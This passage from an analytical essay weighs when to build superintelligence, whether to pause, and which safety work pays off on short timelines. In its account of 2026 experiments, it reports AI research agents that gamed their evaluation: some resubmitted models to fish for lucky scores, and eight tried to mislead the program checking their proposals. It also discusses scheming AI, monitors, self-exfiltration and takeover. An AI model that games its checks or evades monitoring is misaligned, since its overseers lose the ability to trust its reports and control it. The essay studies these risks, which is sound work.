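These calculations don't cover how a government would carry out a pause, and Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. A pause that comes too early might achieve little and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Development might move to military programmes or to less careful countries. Computers and algorithms might keep improving while large AI systems were banned, making progress sudden and dangerous when the ban ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, or require a system of control that a future dictator could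 use.

He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses some of its lead over its rivals to make its system safer. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he also says the leading companies are only a few months apart, which leaves little time. An agreement between governments could last longer and include inspections of the largest AI data centres, but it would carry a greater risk of cheating or of a ban that never ends.

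Bostrom says the models don't support any particular policy by themselves. He summarizes their practical implications as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards a system capable of superintelligence, then be ready to slow down before launching it fully. Those who quote the paper as a case for speed often leave out the part about slowing down. Most of his scenarios include some kind of pause, which would achieve little without researchers prepared to use it.

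The first half of the advice is harder to defend when timelines are short. Faster development might leave less time to build the tests and methods that a late pause depends on. Bostrom's model counts the steady safety progress that people lose by hurrying, but it assumes that the burst of safety progress at the end will be just as large no matter how little preparation came before it.

### Why longer lives matter more than higher incomes

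Jones's 2024 economics paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, had already studied a similar choice. In it, a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value to people as they get richer. If AI also lowers the death rate, the planner should accept a much larger total risk.

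A rough calculation with the numbers from Jones's later work on safety spending shows why. In that work, a life with 40 years left is worth about 180 years of consumption, so each year of life is worth 4.5 times what a person consumes in it. Under the same assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only about 22% better, and people would accept at most an 18% risk of death for it. If AI instead doubled their remaining life and left their income unchanged, they would accept a risk of up to 50%.

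A person who can already afford a comfortable home would gain little from owning ten, but another healthy decade would be as enjoyable as the last. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mostly on whether AI will lengthen lives. If AI only made people alive today richer, they would have reason to be far more careful.

### The deaths a delay would cause

Matthew Barnett says a pause in AI development would gravely harm billions of living people, who would miss out on medical advances. He thinks that if a government forces companies to stop work that would have produced a cure, it harms the patients, just as a gunman harms a patient by forcing the surgeon to stop operating.

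A critic replied that failing to help is different from doing harm. People sue a factory that gives them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure. Barnett answered that the death is what matters, whether or not anyone can be sued for it. For a government choosing a policy, he seems right that these deaths should count, but so should deaths caused by launching a dangerous system, which can also kill people who never agreed to it.

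If a successful launch would immediately stop all deaths, each year of delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths. At 82 million expected deaths for each percentage point of extinction risk, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the risk by more than about three-quarters of a point. A smaller reduction would be enough if some of those 62 million people would have died even without the delay, because treatments took time to develop or failed to reach them. Barnett acknowledges that his case depends in large part on the risk being low. A year's delay might remove three-quarters of a point from a 20% risk, but it could hardly remove that much from a 1% risk.

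### If the long lives never come

Bostrom considers the figure of 1,400 years cautious, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections that kill healthy young people. Several readers of his paper thought the figure was arbitrary. It applies only if the treatments work and everyone receives them. Neither is certain, even if the AI does what its makers want. For example, the owners of the technology might keep the treatments for themselves.

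The next table shows how the go/no-go threshold changes with different assumptions about life after a successful launch. The calculations use Bostrom's method and assume no improvement in the quality of life.

| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk, no discounting | Highest risk, 3% discount rate | Value of one percentage point, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 97% | 44% | 14 years |
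| 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% | 7% | 1.8 years |
| 60 more years | 33% | 15% | 0.6 years |

Without discounting, the highest acceptable risk of extinction stays high even if long lives are unlikely, because a 10% chance of 1,400 years is worth far more than 40 ordinary years. With a 3% discount rate and the same chance of long lives, a 10% risk of extinction would be too high. The undiscounted argument resembles the case for future generations, in which a small chance of an enormous future can outweigh everything else. People who distrust that reasoning when it favours safety should also distrust it when it favours speed.

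People may also be able to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that good treatments for ageing would make a long wait much less dangerous. If we knew that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would expose people to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. He models such cases but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and readers objected that he in effect gives them no chance in his main tables. The omission matters little for a two-year delay, since a major treatment is unlikely to reach most of the world by then, but it matters much more for his comparison with never launching, where he assumes that medicine won't improve for the rest of our lives.

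### An average can hide who dies

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the share of people who die at launch. One reader noticed that, in the go/no-go calculation, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would consider the second option monstrous, but the first seems worse to anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

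Bostrom replied that his simplest calculation was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and that there may be a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing technology to progress. The lottery would also divide people into a lucky few and a majority who die, whereas in an extinction everyone shares the same fate. These distinctions are reasonable, but the models don't include them. The reader pointed out that in the timing model, too, the best time to launch can come while the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, that time comes when the risk is 32%.

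Other readers objected that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if it left people alive in misery. Bostrom's models, like Jones's, leave such harms out, so his thresholds may be too high.

### What people alive today would choose

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that people care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Most would think the question absurd. If we launch superintelligence anyway because we think they misunderstand their own interests, we are deciding for them what risks to take with their lives.

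Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. An old woman might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want to hurry for hers, so he thinks these wishes may roughly cancel out. This argument covers relatives who are already alive, but not the wish to have children later or the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom has agreed that people don't want the world to end, and that including this wish would require a different analysis.

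Even a modest concern of this kind can change the timing considerably. Suppose people would give up 10% of their own expected life to make the future safer. In the earlier case, with a 20% risk that falls by 20% a year, they could wait about 11 years instead of 3.2, and the risk at launch would be 1.7% instead of 9.8%. A small sacrifice allows a large reduction in risk because, near the date that is best for purely selfish people, waiting longer shortens their expected lives only slightly.

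Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without informed agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. He admits that requiring everyone to agree might be too much, since it would amount to a ban. In Bostrom's own comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation. Bostrom has answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. That is true, but a company that launched superintelligence on its own would be making the choice for eight billion people without asking them.

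### The future people Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom says that he counts only people who already exist. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done". He has since said that he would not endorse this person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks it may be part of a better view and so is worth studying on its own.

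Haggstrom finds this hard to excuse. He worries that Bostrom can disown the conclusions as mere results of a calculation while company leaders use them to justify haste. His complaint is about how people may use the paper and doesn't show that the calculation is wrong. Philosophers regularly work out what follows from views they don't fully accept. But the choice of view largely determines the result here. In Bostrom's 2003 paper on astronomical waste, reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the timing model, the same reduction is worth a delay of about six months when the risk is 20%.

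The gap arises because some people alive today die before the launch with each year of delay. For someone who counts all future generations, new people replace those who die, and the main drawback of waiting is the chance that another disaster ends civilisation first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that compares the risk from AI with this background risk. If other dangers carry a 5% risk of existential catastrophe per century and the AI risk is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.04 percentage points. For people alive today, the threshold was 0.5 points with actual death rates and 1.9 in Bostrom's model.

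Someone who gives weight to both groups would set the bar in between. Everyone whose bar is below half a point would agree to a year's delay that removed a whole point, however much they disagreed about future generations. They would still need to know whether a year of safety work can remove that much.

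## Whether a few years are enough for safety work to matter

Every estimate of the value of safety work so far has multiplied the stakes by the amount of risk the work removes. Research that finishes after an AI takeover removes none, so its estimated value is zero whether one counts eight billion lives or ten trillion. The amount of risk removed is also the number with the least evidence behind it, because Jones had to guess it, as did Shulman and Thornley.

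Safety work doesn't have to achieve much to be worth funding, though. With a catastrophe three years away, $100 billion a year would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by about 0.01 percentage points. Anyone who says it is too late has to argue that the work can't achieve even this, or that spending the money another way would improve safety more.

### The case that it is too late

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". The April Fools' Day date suggested a joke, but Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky's pessimism has not changed since. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend, "or even try very hard".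 He called survival "unattainable", and he has told a newspaper columnist that the columnist's chance of being killed by AI was 99.5%.

His 2025 book with Nate Soares gives the reasons. Companies build an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem with three kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often show up only after launch, a nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to hold against an intelligent attacker who looks for a case the designers missed. Superintelligence would combine all three, and the system itself could be the attacker.

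They also doubt that weaker AI could do the research for us. It might help people find faults inside a system, but that wouldn't fix them. An AI clever enough to find the fix on its own would already be too dangerous to trust, and people couldn't tell whether its answer was right. Methods that worked on weaker systems might still fail on the first one able to kill everyone, which would leave no chance to try again.

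Kraus replies that the comparisons prove less than they seem to. Much of the book's argument relies on a comparison with natural selection, which produced people who want ice cream instead of as many children as possible. But AI companies can stop partway, test the results and change the conditions, and no engineer was there to do that during evolution. He also sees no strong reason to expect a sudden jump from AI that is safe to study to AI that can kill everyone. If systems improve gradually, each generation could help make the next one safer.

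This shows that 99.5% is far more confidence than the pessimists' arguments support. It doesn't show that alignment is easy, and Kraus doesn't claim that it is. Since a reduction of 0.01 points is enough to justify a large programme, reasonable doubt about the pessimists' case strongly supports having one.

### Too late for research, or for everything?

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment research won't finish in time, but that other measures could still help. They want a treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death" (quoted in The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*). His institute, MIRI, has changed its work accordingly, saying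 in January 2024 that it would continue its research but expected policy and communications to take priority (MIRI, 2024).

Policy counts as safety work too, so even the best-known pessimists favour funding some of it. A commenter in a later online debate went further, writing that short timelines very likely mean "we're just dead" and that governance alone could prevent that. Those claims are consistent only if governments are very unlikely to act, which is a forecast about politics and gives little evidence about what research can do.

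Yudkowsky also proposed a way to keep working when the chances look terrible. According to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to his essay, he advised people to maximise the "log odds" of survival. On that scale, doubling the odds always counts the same, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is as good as raising it from 33% to 50%. This may help the morale of people who think they are losing, but it is misleading for a funder, because the first change adds one percentage point to the chance of survival and the second adds 17. The reply accepts the goal for the sake of argument but calls talk of dying demoralising. It recommends the attitude of a card player who is behind and looks for the cards that could still win.

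A very low chance of survival isn't a reason to stop spending on safety work, unless the work has almost no effect on that chance. Suppose the chance is only 0.1% and a programme doubles it. That removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, ten times the reduction needed to justify spending $100 billion a year for three years.

### A plan for two or three years

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, asked what an AI company should do if it would accept at most a three-month delay and expected to build an AI by 2027 that could replace a top researcher. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. He assumed no scientific breakthroughs, no major treaties or laws, and only somewhat better versions of researchers' existing tools.

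He set two minimum goals. Security must be strong enough that neither thieves nor the AI itself can copy the system out of the company. And the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be "scheming", meaning secretly working against its overseers, unless they can detect or stop it. If both goals are met, the company can put that AI to work on safety, where he imagines it doing a century of human research in less than a year. His plan therefore aims to reach the point where most of the research would begin.

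The work he puts first uses existing methods. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and he wants companies to keep it readable, even if that doubles the cost of ordinary uses. Other programs would monitor that reasoning and the system's actions for signs of trouble. Some of these monitors cost almost nothing to run, yet he thought nobody had tried very hard to make them work in practice. He also wants better tests, more study of how scheming develops, and much stronger security.

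Hobbhahn gives basic research a lower priority. He wants it to continue, but thinks that working out the fundamentals first is too risky when time is short. Some practical goals also don't fit his timeline. A company probably can't put every recommended security measure in place within two or three years, and some defences take so long to develop that the company must start on them before they seem necessary. He thinks the strict safety culture he would like is probably impossible to create.

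Hobbhahn called the post "low-effort" and compared the plan to adding brakes to a car before anyone has considered seat belts. He also acknowledged that the plan might be inconsistent, since a company that won't wait more than three months may not accept higher running costs. One reader pointed out that the plan omits governments. A plan that included them would train people to explain the dangers to senior officials, prepare for emergencies, and draft rules that a suddenly alarmed government could adopt. The AI Futures Project has since published its own road map, starting from a timeline like that of *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list rather than a forecast.

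### Leaving the rest to AI researchers

If AI will soon do research, a theory that people can't finish before 2028 might still be worth starting. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that future AIs could use half-finished work to decide what to research. Without it, people would have to rely on the AIs' own judgement about which problems matter. The essay applies this argument even to theories that people would need decades to make useful, such as theories of how an ideal agent should make decisions.

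Readers objected that AIs will continue a line of research only if somebody assigns it to them, and that the companies that own most of the computers may not be interested. Others replied that anyone can use nearly the best models today. The response was that companies might stop selling access once the models become too dangerous or too valuable. Another objection was that a flawed theory could mislead the AI. One reader thought short timelines still made such research about ten times less useful, and suspected that theorists liked the argument because it let them carry on as before.

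The argument also assumes that people can trust the AI that takes over the research. If they can't, a better list of research questions won't help much, and Hobbhahn's two minimum goals come first. On a two-year timeline, then, theory can supplement near-term work but is a poor substitute for it.

### What can pay off in time

The next table sorts safety work by how long it takes to affect the AI systems that companies build. The entries are rough judgements that draw on Hobbhahn's plan and the evidence below.

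| Kind of work | Time until it helps | If AI is two years away | If AI is five years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying known methods, such as monitoring and training against known faults | Days to months | Useful | Useful |
| Stronger security | Months to several years | Only the most urgent parts | Mostly achievable |
| Laws and treaties | Weeks after a shock, otherwise years | Worth preparing, may not pass | A realistic chance |
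| New theory | Years to decades | Only if AI finishes it | Mostly the same |
| Training new people | A year or more with related skills, five or more from the start of a doctorate | Only people who are nearly ready | Useful, except for the longest courses |

Policy work is the kind whose timing is hardest to predict, because it depends on events. The United States passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. A draft treaty can sit unused for four years before it becomes essential. Preparation is therefore worth funding even when a law looks unlikely, provided the text is ready when politicians want it.

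A five-year horizon adds security, law and people to the list but helps little with theory that needs decades. How much theory can contribute depends on what AI researchers can do, which two experiments in 2026 tested directly.

### Ten faults that AI researchers reduced

In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models that already help to build their successors could also help with alignment research. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported the largest test so far in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave each team of five AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one fault to fix in a small AI model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours, and the five agents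 could see each other's results.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that was honest in 40% of tests and is now honest in 85% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers used three to five tests for each fault and combined the scores by geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

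| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or hidden actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
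| Social bias | Lets a person's social group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading | 79% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how people score its work | 96% |

The agents might have learned to pass those particular tests without fixing the faults. To check, Chen and colleagues kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the trained models behaved better in almost all of another set of simulated conversations.

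The comparison with people is less clear. The team asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But each researcher had one attempt and couldn't see a score and improve, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a fair comparison. Comparing costs is more useful, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

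One result bears on the plan to leave unfinished theories to AI. The team started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well, so AI researchers may not need our half-finished ideas. But they may still benefit from earlier human research. Every run began by reading the published literature, and when the team removed that step from one run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though a single run is only weak evidence.

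The team also tried a more realistic case, in which a weaker AI trains a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. The early version had already received some safety training, and the comparison covers only the ten faults, so Sonnet 5 did not replace Anthropic's whole process.

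The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and eight tried to mislead the program that checked their proposals. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but another copy of Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, and the count includes only what it caught. An AI that seriously wanted to deceive its overseers would be harder to catch.

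This is good evidence that a two-year timeline leaves room for useful work, since the search for each fix took two days or less. But it applies to faults people already know how to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a fault that appears only once an AI is powerful enough to exploit it, and agents have no score to improve until someone has seen or predicted the fault.

### Two papers the authors rejected

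Open-ended research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper, partly by staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model and additional computing credit. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

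Both papers were rejected, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, with human help only for software repairs and similar logistics. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas were also much like the human authors' own. But they lacked judgement. They dropped good ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

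Criticism didn't help the agents much. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but didn't rethink the research. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better AI researchers. But both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether these reviewers could recognise a good one.

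Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that AI had written them. The low scores and detailed criticisms make it unlikely that bias explains the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a repeat of one experiment. The finding may not last, though. The team plans further tests with newer models, and twelve colleagues it surveyed beforehand gave a median 30% chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper. Most of them also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering.

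Hobbhahn had predicted that in 2026 AI would sometimes produce research good enough for a top conference. Two failures can't rule out "sometimes", but they are a reason not to rely on it. The experiments suggest that AI can already multiply the safety work that people know how to score, but that in the summer of 2026 it could not yet be trusted to finish a theory. The theorist's best reply is that the agents lacked a sense of which approaches deserve more than an afternoon's work, and that good unfinished work might supply it.

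Neither study tested the situation that worries pessimists most, in which people oversee an AI that does research, is more capable than they are, and tries to deceive them. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their fixes last through extensive further training on other tasks. Neither study measured the chance of a catastrophe, so we don't know how much closing 82% of a gap in honesty tests reduces the risk from dishonest AI.

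### Buying time

The amount of safety work done before superintelligence depends on when it arrives, so delaying it is also a form of safety work. Delay matters more when AI systems can do research, because they can speed up both safety and capability research. Chen and colleagues warn that safety research may gain less. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some dangerous faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so each test of a fix would also take days. If AI makes capability research ten times faster and safety research three times faster, more safety work will get done each year than before, but the problem may still be further from a solution at the end of the year.

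Hobbhahn's imaginary company would accept a delay of three months. For people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes about half a percentage point of risk, so three months would have to remove about an eighth of a point. If the risk is 20%, that is less than a hundredth of it, which seems possible if the company has useful work ready. A search like Chen's takes two days, so a team could run 45 in a row. Three months would be too short to rebuild a company's security, and it would do almost nothing for theoretical work that takes decades unless AI could take that work over.

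Extra time also does little for a stuck researcher. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an extra 24 hours at the original deadline. One agent tried a new method, which failed, and the other submitted a final draft that its own AI reviewer still rated a "Weak Reject". People are better than these agents at changing course, but a company that pauses should still be able to say what it will do with the time and what result would persuade it to continue.

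A treaty of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares want would give safety work years more time. The main obstacle is political, and they doubt that frightening events will change that, because they think humanity responds badly to shocks. Kraus finds this too sweeping. He thinks lost jobs, scams and attacks with AI-designed diseases could all alarm the public before superintelligence arrives, and the public might then support either a treaty or milder rules. If he is right, governments may provide some of the time that safety work needs, though they currently show no interest in doing so.

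### How fast money can turn into safety

Fixing a known fault costs $960 for five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each, plus roughly 75 hours of training on one chip. At those prices, a funder with $100 billion would run out of faults to fix long before running out of money. Even on the harder research, both of Kirgis's main agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

Good tests are scarcer. Chen and colleagues accepted a test only after extensive checks, and as models improve, people have to find harder tests. Hobbhahn expected building the tests for his monitors to take at least as much work as building the monitors. He thought the field had plenty of room to grow. He wanted about a hundred times as much of one kind of research on containing untrustworthy AI, and a full team in every company to build monitors. These are one specialist's opinions about what would be useful, and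 they don't show that there are enough skilled people to do the work.

New people can contribute fairly soon. The 28 researchers in Chen's experiment had all spent at least a year on AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. This shows that a few years can be enough for some people. It doesn't show how many newcomers get that far, because the team chose the researchers for this experience.

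AI conferences show what can go wrong when a field grows faster than its supply of experienced people. According to research that Kirgis and colleagues cite, organisers increasingly had to rely on reviewers who were inexperienced or worked on other subjects as submissions multiplied. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Those results come from AI research in general, and reviewers would disagree somewhat in a field of any size. In safety, though, a wrong verdict could lead a company to rely on a method that doesn't work.

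AI systems that do research will add to this load, because they can produce papers with little effort, while experts took days to grade two of them carefully. If AI is two or three years away, experienced people's time is therefore the main limit on how fast a safety programme can grow. A funder should then use that time for designing tests and checking results before using it to supervise large numbers of beginners.

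## Which arrival dates to prepare for

Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so their employers have to choose which arrival dates their work should prepare for. In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord splits Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for expert-level AI by American presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. By this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

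Ord compares officials who pick the date they like to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Waiting for forecasters to agree is no better, because they probably won't agree until the AI is nearly here, when only crude responses remain. A planner therefore has to divide effort among several dates, weighting each by its probability times the leverage of work aimed at it. If a team's work would do twice as much good for a 2028 arrival as for a 2040 one, but 2040 is three times as likely, the team should spend more of its time on 2040.

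### The case for favouring early dates

If AI arrives in 2028, most governments and universities will have had little time to prepare, so the few people already working on safety will have done a large share of the work. By 2045 many others will probably have joined them, so one more researcher will make less difference.

An early arrival is also probably more dangerous. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does and a 5% risk if it arrives later. Early arrival then contributes six percentage points of risk and later arrival four, so most of the risk comes from early arrival even though it is unlikely.

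Early dates are also easier to plan for. AI that arrives in 2028 will probably come from one of today's leading companies and resemble today's models, while nobody knows who will lead in 2045 or with what technology. Planners who prepare for 2028 will still have years to change course if AI arrives later, whereas those who prepare for 2045 would have no such chance if it arrived in 2028.

These reasons have limits. Some slow projects, such as building a community of safety researchers in China, must start now to be ready by 2040. And if an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster whatever anyone did, the same effort would achieve more if it went toward preparing for a later one.

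### Three dates compared

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor accept that early dates are riskier and more neglected, but argue that this doesn't settle which dates to prepare for. They compare three dates by which AI might do all the research needed to improve AI.

| Date | Who probably gets there first | The world at that point | Progress afterwards |
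|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | One of today's leading American companies | Much like today's, with little AI outside the software industry and no binding treaties on it | Very fast, mostly through better software |
| End of 2035 | Probably the United States, possibly China | Governments and companies have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above | Slower |
| End of 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | AI has long been part of the economy, and people understand its risks better | Slower still, perhaps with time to use human-level AI for safety work |

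MacAskill and Taylor also separate preventing a takeover from improving the future if people avoid one. Work of the latter kind might stop a small group from using AI to seize power, or help the public tell truth from AI-made propaganda. Both kinds of work increase the same product:

expected value = chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future without takeover

Suppose people have an 80% chance of avoiding takeover, and the future would be worth 50 out of 100 if they avoid it. The expected value is 40. Raising the chance to 81% adds 0.5, while raising the future's value from 50 to 51 adds 0.8. Preventing takeover therefore matters more at dates when the future would otherwise go well, and improving the future matters more at dates when takeover is unlikely.

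### What the future would be worth

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of a future without takeover by guessing the chance that it would come close to the best possible future. They assumed four things have to go right and multiplied the four probabilities. The table gives their guesses for 2027, 2035 and 2045, in that order.

| What has to go right | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
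| Fewer than 20 people never gain control of nearly all resources | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80%, 87%, 80% |
| No war, plague or similar catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 96%, 95% | 99%, 97%, 96% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 20%, 14% |
| People reflect well on their values and cooperate | 50%, 55%, 40% | 35%, 42%, 40% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

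The guesses in Taylor's first row combine estimates for China and the United States. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead over all other countries, and a 50% chance that a handful of people would control everything if it did. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gains one. The total risk is about 24%. For 2035, Taylor considers a Chinese lead three times as likely but lowers the risk of an American coup to 10%, because slower progress gives people more time to stop one. The total risk is then about 20%.

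MacAskill is much gloomier than Taylor about the future in general, but both rate 2035 highest. In Forethought's summary, the future is worth 30–50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it arrives in 2045. The 90% seems to be a mistake, because Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which makes 2035 about 75% better than 2045 instead of 93%.

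MacAskill and Taylor say the main drawback of an early date is extreme concentration of power, and the main drawback of a late one is the growing influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's. Yet in the row about control by fewer than 20 people, 2035 is only 5–8% better than 2027. Most of the gap comes from the rows about values and reflection, partly because they include the danger that a slightly larger group, perhaps 100 people, takes control. Taylor calls the numbers in those rows "illegible guesses". Someone who doubts that Chinese leadership would make the future so much worse should rate 2045 considerably higher.

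They don't put much weight on the numbers. They had expected late dates to look best, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. They want readers to remember to ask how good the future would be after a takeover is prevented. That advice is sound, but the estimates are too fragile to justify moving much money from one date to another.

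### Advice for researchers and funders

On these estimates, researchers should prepare for a 2027 arrival if doing so would remove at least 30–50% more takeover risk than preparing for a 2035 arrival. MacAskill and Taylor think that people who already know the field and can start immediately probably meet this condition. For example, an engineer who can improve the monitoring of an AI model this month has more influence now than they would in a crowded field in 2035.

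Forethought advises funders who want to prevent AI takeover to concentrate on arrival dates closer to 2035. Money is hard to spend well in a hurry, and Forethought doubts that anyone could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. More time allows organisations to grow and new researchers to train. Slower progress might also give funders a period when they could hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers that people can still control.

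Growth is also a reason to prepare for later dates. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. But governments and other funders would probably also spend more by then, leaving fewer easy ways to reduce the risk.

MacAskill and Taylor advise people who work on improving the future to prepare for AI arriving around 2045, the latest of their target dates. They expect takeover to be less likely by then, because more people will have worked on preventing it and AI will probably improve more gradually. The one good reason they see to doubt this is that today's models learn from human writing, which may make it easier to give them human values, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage. They also expect safety researchers to have less influence over AI projects in 2045, particularly if governments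 or Chinese companies run them, so their advice is tentative.

The arrival date also affects practical choices. If it is 2045, it makes sense to teach secondary-school pupils about AI risk or to help a candidate for a state legislature, who would have time to reach national office. Neither would do much by the end of 2027, so a detailed plan for using existing safety methods would be more useful for that date.

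### An example with two dates

Suppose a safety team gives AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2035. The team could cut the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points if it prepares for the early date, or by 1 point if it prepares for the later one. It thinks that if AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, the future would be worth 1.4 times as much, a figure roughly in the middle of Forethought's range. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice of date depends on whose lives count.

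| | 2027 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 40% |
| Points of risk removed | 1.5 | 1 |
| Value of the future | 1 | 1.4 |
| **Score, counting future generations** | **0.30** | **0.56** |
| Years left to people alive today, compared with 2027 | 1 | 0.82 |
| **Score, counting only people alive today** | **0.30** | **0.33** |

Each score is the product of the probability, the risk removed and what is at stake. The 0.82 is *e*^(−8/40), based on the death rate of one in 40 a year from Bostrom's timing model.

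The team should clearly favour 2035 if it counts future generations, but 2027 and 2035 are almost equally important if it counts only people alive today. In that second case, the team would favour 2027 if the probability of arrival that year rose above 22%, while someone who counted future generations would want at least 37%. So even if two people agree on every forecast, the one who counts only people alive today will give more weight to early dates.

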